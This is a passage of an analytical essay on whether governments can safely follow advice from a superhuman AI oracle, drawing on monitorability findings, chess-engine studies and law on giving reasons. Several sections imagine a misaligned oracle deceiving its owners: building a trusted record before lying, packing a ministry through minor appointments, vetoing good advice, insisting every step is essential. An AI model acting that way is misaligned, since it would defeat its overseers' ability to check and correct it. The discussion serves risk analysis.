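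Some models also need to write down less of their reasoning than earlier ones did. AISI found that, without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models it had tested before was about 6 minutes. The four pages on the prime minister's desk could therefore leave out a good deal of reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when a model would need a long chain of reasoning to misbehave.

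Developers are more confident about the models themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely" in the models it covers, though it lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. If "very unlikely" means a 2% chance, an owner could be 98% sure that a model is sound. That is enough to justify following its advice when a misaligned oracle could do nine times as much harm as a sound one could do good, but not when it could do a hundred times as much, as it might in a decision about nuclear weapons.

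### Asking several oracles

A government that can't be sure of one oracle might consult three and act only if they agree. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If these risks are independent, the chance that all three are misaligned is only 1 in 1,000. But the risks probably aren't independent, because developers use similar methods and much of the same data. If half of each oracle's risk comes from flaws that all three would share, the chance is about 5%, so consulting two more oracles only halves the risk. Different systems can share a flaw, as when five other superhuman Go programs were vulnerable to the same trap as KataGo.

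Requiring agreement also gives each oracle a veto. If the risks are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three is misaligned, and a misaligned oracle could block good advice by disagreeing. Aligned oracles will sometimes disagree too. The prime minister could ask them to debate, but a superhuman oracle may be able to argue persuasively for either side. In the first game of Deception Chess, the winner misjudged which advisor was honest even after two and a half hours of discussion.

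Consulting several oracles is most useful when they can support their criticisms of each other's advice with something a person can check. If one oracle says that the plan would expose a naval base and gives the base's position on a chart, an officer can check that position. The officer has no such way to settle a disagreement about how the neighbour's ruling party will react.

### Limiting the harm

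Owners can also limit themselves to questions where a bad answer would do limited damage. If the most they can lose is 5 units and they stand to gain 10, they need to be only 33% sure of the oracle. Even a very suspicious government could then use it for a lot of work. Advice about where to look for more evidence often carries little risk, as do plans the government can reverse. If a temporary concession would have the same effect on the neighbour, the prime minister might give up the fishing rights for one season and see what happens.

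The drawback is that the oracle cannot help with the largest decisions. In the earlier example of 103 recommendations, a government that used its oracle only for the 100 minor ones would keep a quarter of the advantage.

It would also have to recognise which questions are minor, and a misaligned oracle might be better at judging this. Suppose the oracle advises on 200 civil service appointments over five years. Each is easy to reverse, but together they could fill a ministry with people who trust whatever the oracle recommends.

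### Rewarding accuracy alone

A third approach is to build an oracle whose only aim is to be accurate. However, such an oracle can sometimes make a forecast come true by publishing it. If it predicts that talks with a neighbouring country will collapse, the government may prepare for failure, and the neighbour may notice. The talks may then collapse because of the forecast, which would still be scored as accurate.

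Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on *Thinking inside the box*, and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way around this, the "counterfactual oracle", in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017).

1. The oracle writes its answer, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random process occasionally erases the answer before anyone can read it.
3. If it does, an automatic system later compares the erased answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
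4. If people read the answer, the oracle's reward does not depend on it.

The oracle therefore earns nothing by influencing its readers, and does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

This works for a question like whether the talks will fail if the government carries on as planned. The prime minister can't use it to learn whether the concession would work, because the government would be unlikely to concede without reading the advice. The developers could ask for a forecast that applies only if the government concedes, but they could score it only in the rare cases where the answer was erased and the government conceded anyway.

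Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design restricts the oracle to choosing from a short list of answers that people have written in advance. This leaves it little room to flatter or manipulate anyone, but it can recommend the concession only if the list includes it, and the list will leave out the best plan if nobody in the cabinet thought of it. A misaligned oracle could also choose the worse option, even from a list of two.

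Both designs also depend on the AI aiming for the reward that its developers set. Training selects for systems that score well, and a system with other aims could also score well for as long as it had reason to. An oracle with a perfect accuracy score might aim to be accurate, or it might be waiting to give a false answer to a more important question.

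## Following only part of a plan

A cabinet that half trusts its oracle will probably keep the parts of a plan it likes rather than reject the whole plan. The oracle advises the prime minister to give up the fishing rights before the talks and ask for nothing in return. An obvious compromise is to give up the rights but ask for something modest, such as lower tariffs. This looks like following half the advice, so the foreign minister might expect about half the benefit.

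Giving up the fishing rights but demanding something in return could easily be worse than ignoring the oracle. Suppose the plan works because moderates in the neighbour's ruling party can point to an unconditional gift. With a demand attached, they can no longer do that, and their rivals treat the concession as an opening bid. The country then loses the fishing rights without gaining any goodwill.

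### The second best

Economists know a general version of this problem as the theory of the second best. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting the others may make things worse. For example, breaking up a monopoly usually helps, because monopolists produce too little and charge too much. But if a monopoly pollutes a river and the government can't stop the pollution, the monopoly's low output at least limits the damage. Breaking it up would increase both output and pollution, and people may end up worse off.

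Under the theory of the second best, dropping one step of a plan can make the remaining steps harmful, but it doesn't always. If a factory in one town pollutes and a bakery in another has a monopoly, breaking up the bakery is still a good idea even if the pollution continues, because the two problems are unrelated. A cabinet that drops one step therefore needs to know which of the others depended on it, and it usually won't know this if it can't understand the advice.

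### Two steps, then ten

Suppose that two steps together gain 10 units, that either one alone loses 5, and that officials take each step with probability *t*, independently of the other. They take both with probability *t*² and exactly one with probability 2*t*(1 − *t*), so the expected value is

10*t*² − 5 × 2*t*(1 − *t*) = 20*t*² − 10*t*.

This is negative whenever *t* is below 0.5. A government that takes each step a quarter of the time loses 1.25 units on average and would do better to switch the oracle off. At *t* = 0.9, the plan gains 7.2 units on average. If each step had been worth 5 units by itself, the plan would have gained 9.

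The rough formula in the first section, *a* × *b* × *c*, left out this effect. With moderate values for *a*, *b* and *c*, decision-makers kept 79% of the edge. If they took each step of the two-step plan with probability 0.79, they would keep only 46%.

Treating the two steps as independent is pessimistic, since officials who see that nobody has taken the first step may skip the second. If they never take the second step without the first, the expected value is 15*t*² − 5*t*, and the plan is worthwhile when *t* is above a third.

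Longer plans are more likely to fail if they depend on every step. If a plan has ten steps and officials carry out each one 90% of the time, they complete all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To complete the whole plan nine times in ten, they would have to carry out each step 99% of the time. The low completion rate matters little if the steps are separate improvements, because officials still carry out nine of the ten on average.

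A half-followed plan can also damage the oracle's reputation. If the prime minister gives up fishing grounds, demands lower tariffs and gets nothing, the newspapers will report that the government took a computer's advice and lost its fishing grounds. The cabinet may then trust the next recommendation less, even though the government never followed all of the last one.

### Mixing advice with habit

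Grand-Clément and Pauphilet built a general model of this problem. A decision-maker passes through a series of situations and has a habitual response to each. An algorithm recommends a different set of responses. In each situation, the decision-maker follows the recommendation with probability *t* and otherwise falls back on habit:

actual behaviour = *t* × recommended policy + (1 − *t*) × habitual policy.

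The model doesn't depend on why people override the algorithm. Distrust, private information and laziness all simply lower *t*.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet proved that people who deviate even rarely from the best plan can end up worse off than people who got no advice. For any level of adherence below 100% and any size of loss, there is a decision problem in which they do at least that much worse. The proof uses an abstract example with five states, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that one of them could represent a newly introduced medical treatment.

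| Situation | Doctor's habit | Algorithm's plan |
|---|---|---|
| New patient | Old treatment | New treatment |
| Patient on the old treatment | Right follow-up | Wrong follow-up |
| Patient on the new treatment | Wrong follow-up | Right follow-up |

The right follow-up leads to lasting health, worth 1 unit in every later period, and the wrong one leads to lasting illness, worth nothing. The new treatment also brings a one-time bonus of 0.1. The plan contains a bad instruction for patients on the old treatment, but this does no harm if the whole plan is followed, because no patient would be on the old treatment.

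A patient gets well if both of the doctor's choices come from habit or both come from the plan. A patient falls ill if the doctor mixes them, which happens with probability 2*t*(1 − *t*). If *H* is the value of lasting health, the expected result is approximately

*H* × [1 − 2*t*(1 − *t*)] + 0.1*t*.

If each period counts 99% as much as the one before it, *H* is about 98. A doctor without advice achieves 98, and one who always follows the plan achieves 98.1. A doctor who follows it 90% of the time achieves only about 80.5. Even a doctor who follows it 99% of the time loses about 1.8 units compared with having no advice, which is about 18 times the 0.1 units gained by always following the plan.

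This example is deliberately extreme, since it puts a lifetime of health at risk for a tiny bonus. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet found smaller losses in simulations of more ordinary problems. In one, an algorithm advised an operator on when to repair a machine. If the operator's habit was never to repair it, advice that assumed perfect adherence did up to 13% worse than advice suited to the actual adherence. The loss was at most 4% if the operator's habit was to repair the machine once it broke. In another simulation, about drug doses, the largest loss was 6.5% for doctors who habitually gave low doses and almost nothing for those who gave high ones. The harm from partial adherence therefore depends heavily on what people do when they ignore the advice.

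Mixing habit with the plan can even help. If the "wrong" follow-ups in the example had led to better health than the "right" ones, a doctor who mixed the two would have done better than one who followed either alone. This can happen only if the plan has flaws. A superhuman oracle's plans will have some, so a cabinet's changes might occasionally improve them.

### Advice for a client who will stray

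Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose recommending whatever works best given the expected adherence. In the medical example, the algorithm would first correct its advice about the old treatment. It would then compare the two treatments from the point where the doctor has just started one of them. The old treatment is worth 99 units from there, because the doctor reliably achieves lasting health with it. The new one is worth 0.1 + 99*t*, so the algorithm should recommend it only if *t* is above 99.9%. Otherwise it should recommend what the doctor already does.

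Advice of this kind never leaves people worse off than their habits would, if the algorithm correctly models the problem and those habits. It also becomes more valuable as people follow it more closely. When adherence is uncertain, the algorithm should plan for the lowest plausible level.

An adviser can also choose when to speak. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) designed an adviser that learns how often its client follows its advice and speaks only when the benefit outweighs a fixed penalty for speaking. They tested it on simulated players of a video game in which a bird collects stars and must avoid walls. It advised a star-chasing player mainly where there were walls, and a cautious player mainly where there were plenty of stars.

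The remedy has a serious drawback for an oracle's owners. In the medical example, the adjusted advice is safe because it is what the doctor would have done anyway, so it gives no edge. Likewise, an oracle that expected the cabinet to add demands to any concession might recommend keeping the fishing rights and trading them for something during the talks. The prime minister would be better off than with the botched concession, but might never learn that a better plan existed. Asking the oracle for two plans would be more useful, one to follow completely and one that would still work after the cabinet's changes.

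The cabinet could also agree to accept or reject each plan as a whole. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that if people choose once between following everything and following nothing, the ordinary best plan is the right one to recommend, however likely they are to accept it. The two-step plan would then gain 10*t* units on average. At *t* = 0.5 it would gain 5, while choosing separately on each step gains nothing. But a government that binds itself this way gives up the chance to stop a plan that is going wrong.

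### Superhuman engines with weak partners

Chess is a good place to test these ideas because researchers can interrupt an engine's plan at any point and count the wins. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) had teams play each other, each made up of a strong program and a weak one. A coin toss before every move decided which partner played, and the partners could not consult. The weak partner was Maia, a program that imitates human players, here at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. A team therefore followed its strong partner's plan about half the time, much like a decision-maker with *t* = 0.5.

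One team's strong partner was Leela, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. The other team's strong partner was one of three programs that the researchers designed to account for a weak partner. In the scores, a draw counts as half a win.

| Strong partner | Score against Leela's team | Score alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Searches ahead using Maia's own judgment | 56.5% | 0.5% |
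| Simulates the next two moves for every possible coin toss | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Leela, retrained on team games | 55.0% | 12.5% |

All three programs lost heavily to Leela when playing without partners, but beat it when each side had a weak partner. Being weaker than Leela isn't enough to explain this, since a team of two Maias scored only 7.5%. The most successful program's moves were slightly worse than Leela's. Each lowered its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's lost 4.21.

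Some of this advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. When Hamade and colleagues changed the program so that it tried only to help its own partner, its score fell from 66.5% to 57%. The lower score is a fairer measure of how much Leela hurt its team by ignoring its partner's limits.

Allowing for the client's limits also requires knowing what they are. The same program scored only 44% when its partner was a weakened version of the engine Stockfish, which was about as strong as Maia but played in a very different style. An oracle that misjudges how its cabinet will behave might therefore do better to recommend the strongest plan without adjusting it for the cabinet's limits.

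### The best move for the person who has to continue

All of Hamade and colleagues' players were programs. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with people in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. They compared the move that Stockfish ranks highest with the move that gives a player of a certain strength the best average result. These can differ because Stockfish's rankings are based on perfect play afterwards. To find the second kind of move, they trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict what players at each rating will do next and how their games will end.

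Twenty chess players each played 30 games. In each game, the player took over just after a single move chosen by one of three methods: Stockfish, the model's estimate of what would suit the player, or typical human play. The player then finished the game alone, with three minutes on the clock and two extra seconds per move.

| Player's rating | Players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 800–1600 | 7 | The tailored move did clearly better than Stockfish's, by over 35 percentage points at the lowest level |
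| 1600–2000 | 6 | The tailored move did clearly better |
| 2000–2400 | 7 | No difference between the tailored move and Stockfish's |

So weaker players often couldn't make use of the strongest move. However, Narayanan and colleagues had picked positions where their model predicted that the tailored move would win at least 20 percentage points more often than Stockfish's move. In simulations from 500,000 randomly chosen positions, the tailored move's advantage was just over 2 points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for those rated 2400. In most positions, then, the strongest move is also fine for a weak player.

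The results for the strongest players are encouraging for the use of oracles. The model had predicted a gap of at least 20 points for them too, but they handled Stockfish's moves without trouble, even though a player rated 2400 is still far weaker than Stockfish. A superhuman adviser's best move can therefore help some people who couldn't have found it themselves, and a competent cabinet might build on a plan it could never have devised.

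The right advice also depends on how much more help the recipient will get. In simulated games for players rated 800, tailored moves did better than Stockfish's when the AI chose up to half of the moves. For players rated 2400, they did better only when it chose no more than about 5%. When the AI chose a larger share, Stockfish's moves were better, presumably because the engine could often follow them up itself. An oracle should therefore recommend its boldest plans to governments that will keep following its advice.

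The move was already on the board, so none of the players could refuse it. The experiment shows what happens when advice stops after one step, but not whether people would have taken that step.

### A few moves at the right moment

The strongest evidence that following only part of a plan can work comes from research on cheating in chess. Keren (2026), in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, had equally strong copies of the chess engine Stockfish, set below full strength, play each other. In some games, Stockfish at its highest setting, which is stronger than the world champion, chose a few of White's moves. Without this help, White averaged 0.51 points per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

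| Moves chosen by the helper | At random moments | At well-chosen moments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested |

One well-timed move helped more than five made at random times. The helper stepped in only when the expected result after its own move was sufficiently better than the expected result after the moves White was likely to play. If it could step in only once, the best rule was to wait for a difference of about 0.2 points. If it could step in three times, the threshold started at 0.13 and rose as it used up its moves.

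A player who let the helper choose every move would almost always win, so the full benefit of its help is about 0.49 points. Using the helper for five randomly chosen moves gained about 15% of that benefit, while using it for three well-timed moves, less than a tenth of a 40-move game, gained about 67%. In the earlier example of 103 recommendations, officials followed 88% of the advice but gained less than half of the available benefit. The share of advice followed can therefore greatly understate or overstate the share of the benefit gained.

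These figures would be lower for people, who more often waste a good position. Keren suggests subtracting about 0.08, in which case three well-timed moves would still provide roughly half the edge. Keren has not yet tested this with human players.

Even the random interventions never lowered White's average score. Strong moves did some good on average even when a weaker player had to follow them up, so the disasters in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's theorem don't seem typical of chess. Keren's helper also had an advantage over an engine that assumes perfect play, because Keren had adjusted the helper's estimates to match how games actually ended.

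A cautious leader might pick worse moments to follow the advice than random selection would. Random selection occasionally includes the moments when the advice makes the greatest difference. A leader who accepts only advice that looks sensible would tend to exclude them, because the advice adds most when it is far from what the leader would have done. On the other hand, leaders sometimes know they are in trouble and ask for help at the right time.

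### Which strategic plans can survive changes

Some strategic advice resembles Keren's well-timed moves, because one decision brings a lasting gain that people of ordinary competence can protect. Calling up Israel's reserves two days before the 1973 attack would have been such a decision. The army already had mobilisation plans and trained officers, so it would not have needed an oracle to run the war. Similarly, a government that orders vaccines early on an oracle's advice still has them if it ignores everything else the oracle recommends.

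Other plans are closer to the two-step example. If an army retreats to lure an enemy into an ambush, but the general in charge of the ambush decides that it is too risky, the army has only given up ground. A country that agrees to disarm but refuses the inspections that would reassure its rival may lose its weapons and remain under suspicion. Plans that involve deception or bargaining are often like this, because each step affects how the other side interprets the rest. The prime minister's concession is probably another example.

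A lot of government work instead consists of many separate decisions. If a hospital network follows an AI's advice for 90% of its patients, it gets roughly 90% of the benefit, since one patient's treatment seldom affects another's. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet found that when decisions are independent in this way, partial adherence reduces the gain but doesn't change what the algorithm should recommend. Premise 4 is therefore weakest for this kind of work and strongest for plans that try to outwit an opponent.

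A cabinet may not be able to tell which sort of plan it has. It could ask the oracle what would happen without each step, and keep together the steps that depend on each other. This would help if the oracle were loyal, but a misaligned oracle could answer that every step is essential, which would pressure the cabinet into accepting the harmful step along with the good ones.

The government could also copy Keren's arrangement by promising to follow, say, three recommendations a year that the oracle itself selects. This might preserve much of the advantage while leaving nearly all decisions to ministers. But the oracle would presumably use its three choices on the largest decisions, where its advice differed most from the cabinet's judgment. Ministers would most want to refuse those recommendations, and a misaligned oracle would wait for the chance to make them.

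## Having to give reasons in public

A cabinet may also abandon a good plan because it can't defend the plan to others. Suppose the prime minister now believes the oracle completely and would accept the blame if the concession failed. Parliament still has to approve any change to the fishing limits. The fishermen can go to court, an ally patrols the same waters, and the fisheries ministry has to withdraw the licences. All of them will ask why the country is giving something away for nothing, and "the oracle recommends it" may satisfy none of them.

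If each of these four groups independently goes along with the plan 80% of the time, all four go along with it only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

"Giving reasons" can mean three different tasks:

| Task | What people ask | What an answer would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | How did the advice arise? | The question the government put to the oracle, the evidence it had and who approved its use |
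| Justifying | Why is this acceptable to the people it binds? | Why fishermen should lose their grounds for the country's benefit |
| Persuading | Why should we help? | Whatever gets the ally to keep patrolling and officials to withdraw the licences |

A government can succeed at one of these and fail at another. It might publish a full account of how it came to follow the oracle and still have no reason to offer a fisherman who is losing his livelihood. It might also persuade everyone with a story unrelated to why it acted.

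### What a government owes its citizens

The best-known account of political justification comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that citizens should defend their use of political power with reasons that others could reasonably accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. He called this public reason. It allows appeals to common sense and uncontroversial science, but an oracle's forecast that no one can check is neither, at least until people generally accept oracles as a source of knowledge. Rawls meant this requirement mainly for constitutional questions and basic justice, so it probably doesn't cover a dispute about fishing rights.

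The legal scholar John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) makes a broader argument about algocracy, a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions.

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's ability to do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

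Danaher supports premise 1 by arguing that a state can't treat citizens as equals if it coerces them and tells them only that its system tends to get better results. Citizens need to be able to examine the factors behind those results, though not every detail. Premise 2 may apply even to an oracle, which leaves the decision to people, because Danaher points out that people who formally keep control may be unable to second-guess a system they don't understand.

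This argument identifies a drawback but does not show that it outweighs everything else. Danaher himself thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures, and he doubts that blocking such systems would be right. If a government refused the concession in order to protect its citizens' understanding, it would also owe them an explanation of what they had lost as a result.

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, puts more weight on how those in power reach their decisions.

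1. Governing well is not enough. Those who govern must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to decide.
2. Reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether they do.
3. Citizens can find this out only if those in power can explain their decisions.

Lazar illustrates premise 2 with a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret lottery and keeps no record of their names. When one of them orders you to pick something up, you cannot tell whether to obey. Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

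The prime minister could meet much of Lazar's demand, which does not require a technical account of how the AI works. The government could disclose what it asked, what evidence the oracle used, who was responsible, and whether small changes in the evidence would have changed the advice. It would have more trouble with Lazar's further claim that a self-governing community needs some access to the reasons for its government's actions. Lazar compares a community without such access to a person who follows horoscopes and happens to do well.

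The comparison seems unfair, because the horoscope reader is merely lucky, while a government may have strong evidence that its oracle is reliable. Patients also take drugs that work for reasons nobody knows, and they don't seem to lose control of their lives. Lazar replies that medicine has clinical trials, doctors whom patients have good reason to trust, and interests that doctor and patient share. Political uses of AI often lack all three.

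That reply is convincing about the concession, which nobody can test and which may come from a misaligned advisor. It also means that the duty to explain is hardest to meet when advice is hardest to verify. Even without this duty, a cautious leader would refuse much of the advice it would block, so estimates of the lost advantage should count that advice only once.

### Experts whom nobody can follow

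One could reply that democracies already rely on expertise that most citizens can't follow. A central bank raises interest rates based on economic models, and millions of people pay more for their mortgages without having seen those models. If that is legitimate, it is not clear why following the advice of an AI that forecasts better would not be.

Danaher accepts that citizens defer to experts in this way, but regards it as a compromise that we should probably give up if we could. Most people would presumably rather keep the central bank. A better answer is that its officials are accountable, because legislators can question them, other economists can criticize their models, and a government can decline to reappoint them.

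An oracle does surprisingly well on some of this, because it can answer questions for hours and its owners can replace it. *Automation Without Understanding* (Jun-Yong Park, 2026) lists questions people should be able to ask about an AI's recommendation, including what the AI was optimising, what evidence it left out and whether it answered the right question. The prime minister's oracle could reply to each of these in fluent English.

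But somebody has to judge the replies. If a central banker talks nonsense, several hundred economists will notice, and the public can rely on them without following the argument. A superhuman oracle has no human peers to check it, though other AI systems might do so if citizens trusted them. Park proposes making an AI state its crucial claims in a form that a computer can check. But Park acknowledges that a valid proof can still rest on false premises, and in this case the doubtful premises are about the neighbour's ruling party.

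Citizens can also hold the prime minister responsible for choosing to rely on the oracle. This preserves some accountability, but it comes after the event and is hard to apply if nobody can tell whether the concession worked.

### What the law demands

In the United States, courts can overturn a federal agency's decision if the agency gave bad reasons for it. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. Its safety agency dropped the rule in 1981, arguing that most manufacturers would choose belts that drivers could detach. In the *State Farm* case (1983), the Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it finds and the choice it makes. Judges also consider only the reasons the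 agency gave when it acted, so its lawyers can't supply better ones later.

An agency that dropped a rule because of an oracle's unexplained advice would probably lose in court, even if the advice was excellent. Its case might be stronger if it could prove that the oracle had forecast road deaths accurately for years, since courts give agencies considerable latitude on technical predictions. It is unclear whether that would be enough.

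A Wisconsin case shows how a court can allow opaque advice and still remove most of its value. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker keeps its workings secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider such scores, but only if other factors independently support the sentence. If the same rule applied to an oracle, officials could use its advice only when they had sufficient reasons without it. They could not act on recommendations that humans could not have justified by themselves, which are the main source of the oracle's edge according to premise 1.

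European law gives individuals a right to an explanation. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the result may help. If the firm claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

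Some of this is possible even for a system nobody understands. A company can change a customer's income in the data, run the program again and report the new result. Nobody can do the same for the concession with much confidence, because the oracle's forecast rests on thousands of interacting estimates.

That right applies to decisions made solely by automated means, which seems to exempt an oracle. But the same court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Having a human approve the decision may therefore not be enough to avoid the duty.

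Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers advice more directly. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it applies when someone makes a decision based on output from certain high-risk AI systems. Anyone who is significantly affected by the decision and believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. An official could perhaps give these without understanding the AI's reasoning.

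Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that a recent amendment delayed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the relevant systems as high-risk. The amendment, which the Council of the European Union (2026) adopted in June, does not change Article 86. The right in that article therefore seems to be in force already, but it may have little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

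### Weaker duties in matters of war

These laws mostly leave out decisions about war and foreign policy. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. American courts do not review the president's own decisions under the standard in *State Farm*. To order a covert operation, a president must sign a written finding that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The president must also inform the congressional intelligence committees, but in exceptional cases can at first tell only eight members of Congress.

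In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues that AI makes this secrecy more dangerous. Outsiders already have trouble seeing what national security agencies do, and now the agencies may not understand their own tools. A committee that obtains every document could still fail to learn why the AI recommended an attack.

So a phone company may have to give a customer more detailed reasons for refusing a €10 contract than a president has to give the public for a covert operation. The law therefore restricts an oracle's owners least where superhuman strategic advice might be most valuable. Politics can still restrict them, because allies and voters may demand reasons that no court would.

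### The case for invading Iraq

On 5 February 2003, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, spent more than an hour presenting the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs, as well as drawings of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim about the laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

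Powell's speech persuaded many Americans. Several newspapers that had been doubtful praised it, and support for war rose in the polls. Listeners could easily follow each step from the evidence to the conclusion, but they could not check whether the defector was telling the truth. A requirement to give convincing reasons would not have stopped Powell's case for war, and might well have stopped a correct but baffling recommendation from an oracle.

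Giving the reasons in public did let outsiders test them, but that couldn't stop a government that was willing to act without their agreement. France, Germany and Russia remained unconvinced, and the United States eventually gave up seeking a resolution to authorise the war. UN nuclear inspectors also examined one of Powell's main exhibits, aluminium tubes that he had presented as probable parts for enriching uranium. On 7 March they reported that Iraq was very unlikely to have wanted the tubes for that, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

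### Ways round the barrier

A prime minister who can't explain the concession could cite the oracle's record instead. This is honest, but comparable decisions are scarce, and mentioning the oracle would reveal to the neighbour where the idea came from. The record also wouldn't answer the fishermen's complaint, because it may show that the country will probably gain but not why they should bear the loss. The government could address this separately by compensating them, and it could defend the payments without understanding the oracle's forecast.

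The oracle could also supply reasons that people would accept. Suppose it recommends the concession because of the neighbour's party politics, but also reports that fish stocks are collapsing and the grounds will soon be worthless. If this is true and the prime minister thinks it justifies the concession by itself, relying on it is not dishonest. People often find a better argument for something after deciding to do it. Lazar considers the objection that human explanations are mostly rationalisations of this kind, and answers that institutions can still show the procedure they followed and the evidence they used.

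It is different if the prime minister knows that the fish would not justify the decision. The public would then debate marine biology and miss any mistake about the neighbour's politics. If a biologist showed that stocks were recovering, the government would have to drop a good plan or invent another reason. Officials who believed the story could also ruin the plan. For example, a diplomat who thought the concession was about fish might ask for lower tariffs in return.

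Courts may reject such substitutes too. When the Trump administration tried to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, it said it needed the data to enforce voting rights. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent the decision back because this reason appeared contrived. The practice is harder to police in politics. Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, said in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the main reason for invading Iraq because it was the one everyone could agree on. When the weapons turned out not to exist, the government's other reasons sounded like excuses.

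The government could also keep the oracle's role secret, though it can't hide the concession itself from people who fish there. Lazar accepts that armed forces can't publish their reasons, and proposes that they explain AI-assisted decisions to elected representatives in a secure setting. This protects the plan, but the representatives can't verify the oracle's forecast any better than the cabinet could. A closed briefing also excludes the outside specialists most likely to notice an error. If the oracle's role becomes known, people may object to the concealment even if they would have accepted the advice.

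Finally, the government could ask the oracle for the best plan that it can defend. Suppose the cabinet's own plan is worth 2 units, the concession is worth 10, and the best defensible plan is worth 7. If the concession has a 41% chance of getting past all four groups and the cabinet otherwise falls back on its own plan, attempting it is worth about

0.41 × 10 + 0.59 × 2 = 5.3.

The defensible plan is therefore the better choice if it is sure to pass. It gains 5 units over the cabinet's own plan, while the concession would gain 8, so the country keeps about 63% of the advantage.

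This looks like the best of the four workarounds, because it needs no deception and a superhuman oracle should be very good at finding plans that people can defend. Its drawback is that the best defensible plan may be worse than the best plan overall. The gap may be small in public health, where people can often recognise a good idea once someone has pointed it out. It is probably larger in bargaining and war, where a plan may work only because nobody, including the other side, understands its purpose.

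### Autocrats and companies

An autocrat can ignore most demands for justification. No independent court will ask for a rational connection between the facts and the order, and newspapers will print whatever reasons the government gives them. Subordinates may not need reasons either. In 1973, Egyptian soldiers successfully crossed the Suez Canal, although hardly any of them had known in advance that they were going to war.

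Those soldiers were carrying out an operation they had rehearsed many times. People need to understand more when they must make decisions the plan doesn't cover. *AI as strategist*, by the economist Joshua Gans, presents a formal model in which a strategy creates value partly by choosing well and partly by getting other people's decisions to fit together. An AI that finds the right choice but can't persuade the people who must carry it out loses much of its advantage. Formal authority can partly make up for this, because people adapt to a choice they expect to last, even if they disagree with it.

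By this reasoning, an autocrat whose orders are certain to stand has less need to persuade. But authority works best on actions that the leader can specify and observe. A general who thinks the plan is mad can obey every explicit order and still hold back the best units. Autocrats also depend on a small group who could remove them. They may owe reasons to only 20 people, but losing those people's support can be more dangerous than losing a vote in parliament. Soviet leaders ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after years of erratic initiatives, including the failed attempt to keep missiles in Cuba. *Pravda* then condemned "hare-brained scheming".

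Companies are freer than democratic governments to choose a strategy. American courts usually leave business decisions alone if directors acted in good faith and informed themselves properly. But in 1985 Delaware's supreme court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on experts they have chosen with reasonable care. It refers to such an expert as a "person", so it is uncertain whether an AI would qualify.

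Companies have less freedom when they exercise power over the public, as the Austrian phone case illustrates. Lazar argues that a platform that decides what millions of people may say online is governing them, and owes them explanations much as a state would. Users' agreement to the terms of service does not remove this duty, because many of them have no reasonable alternative.

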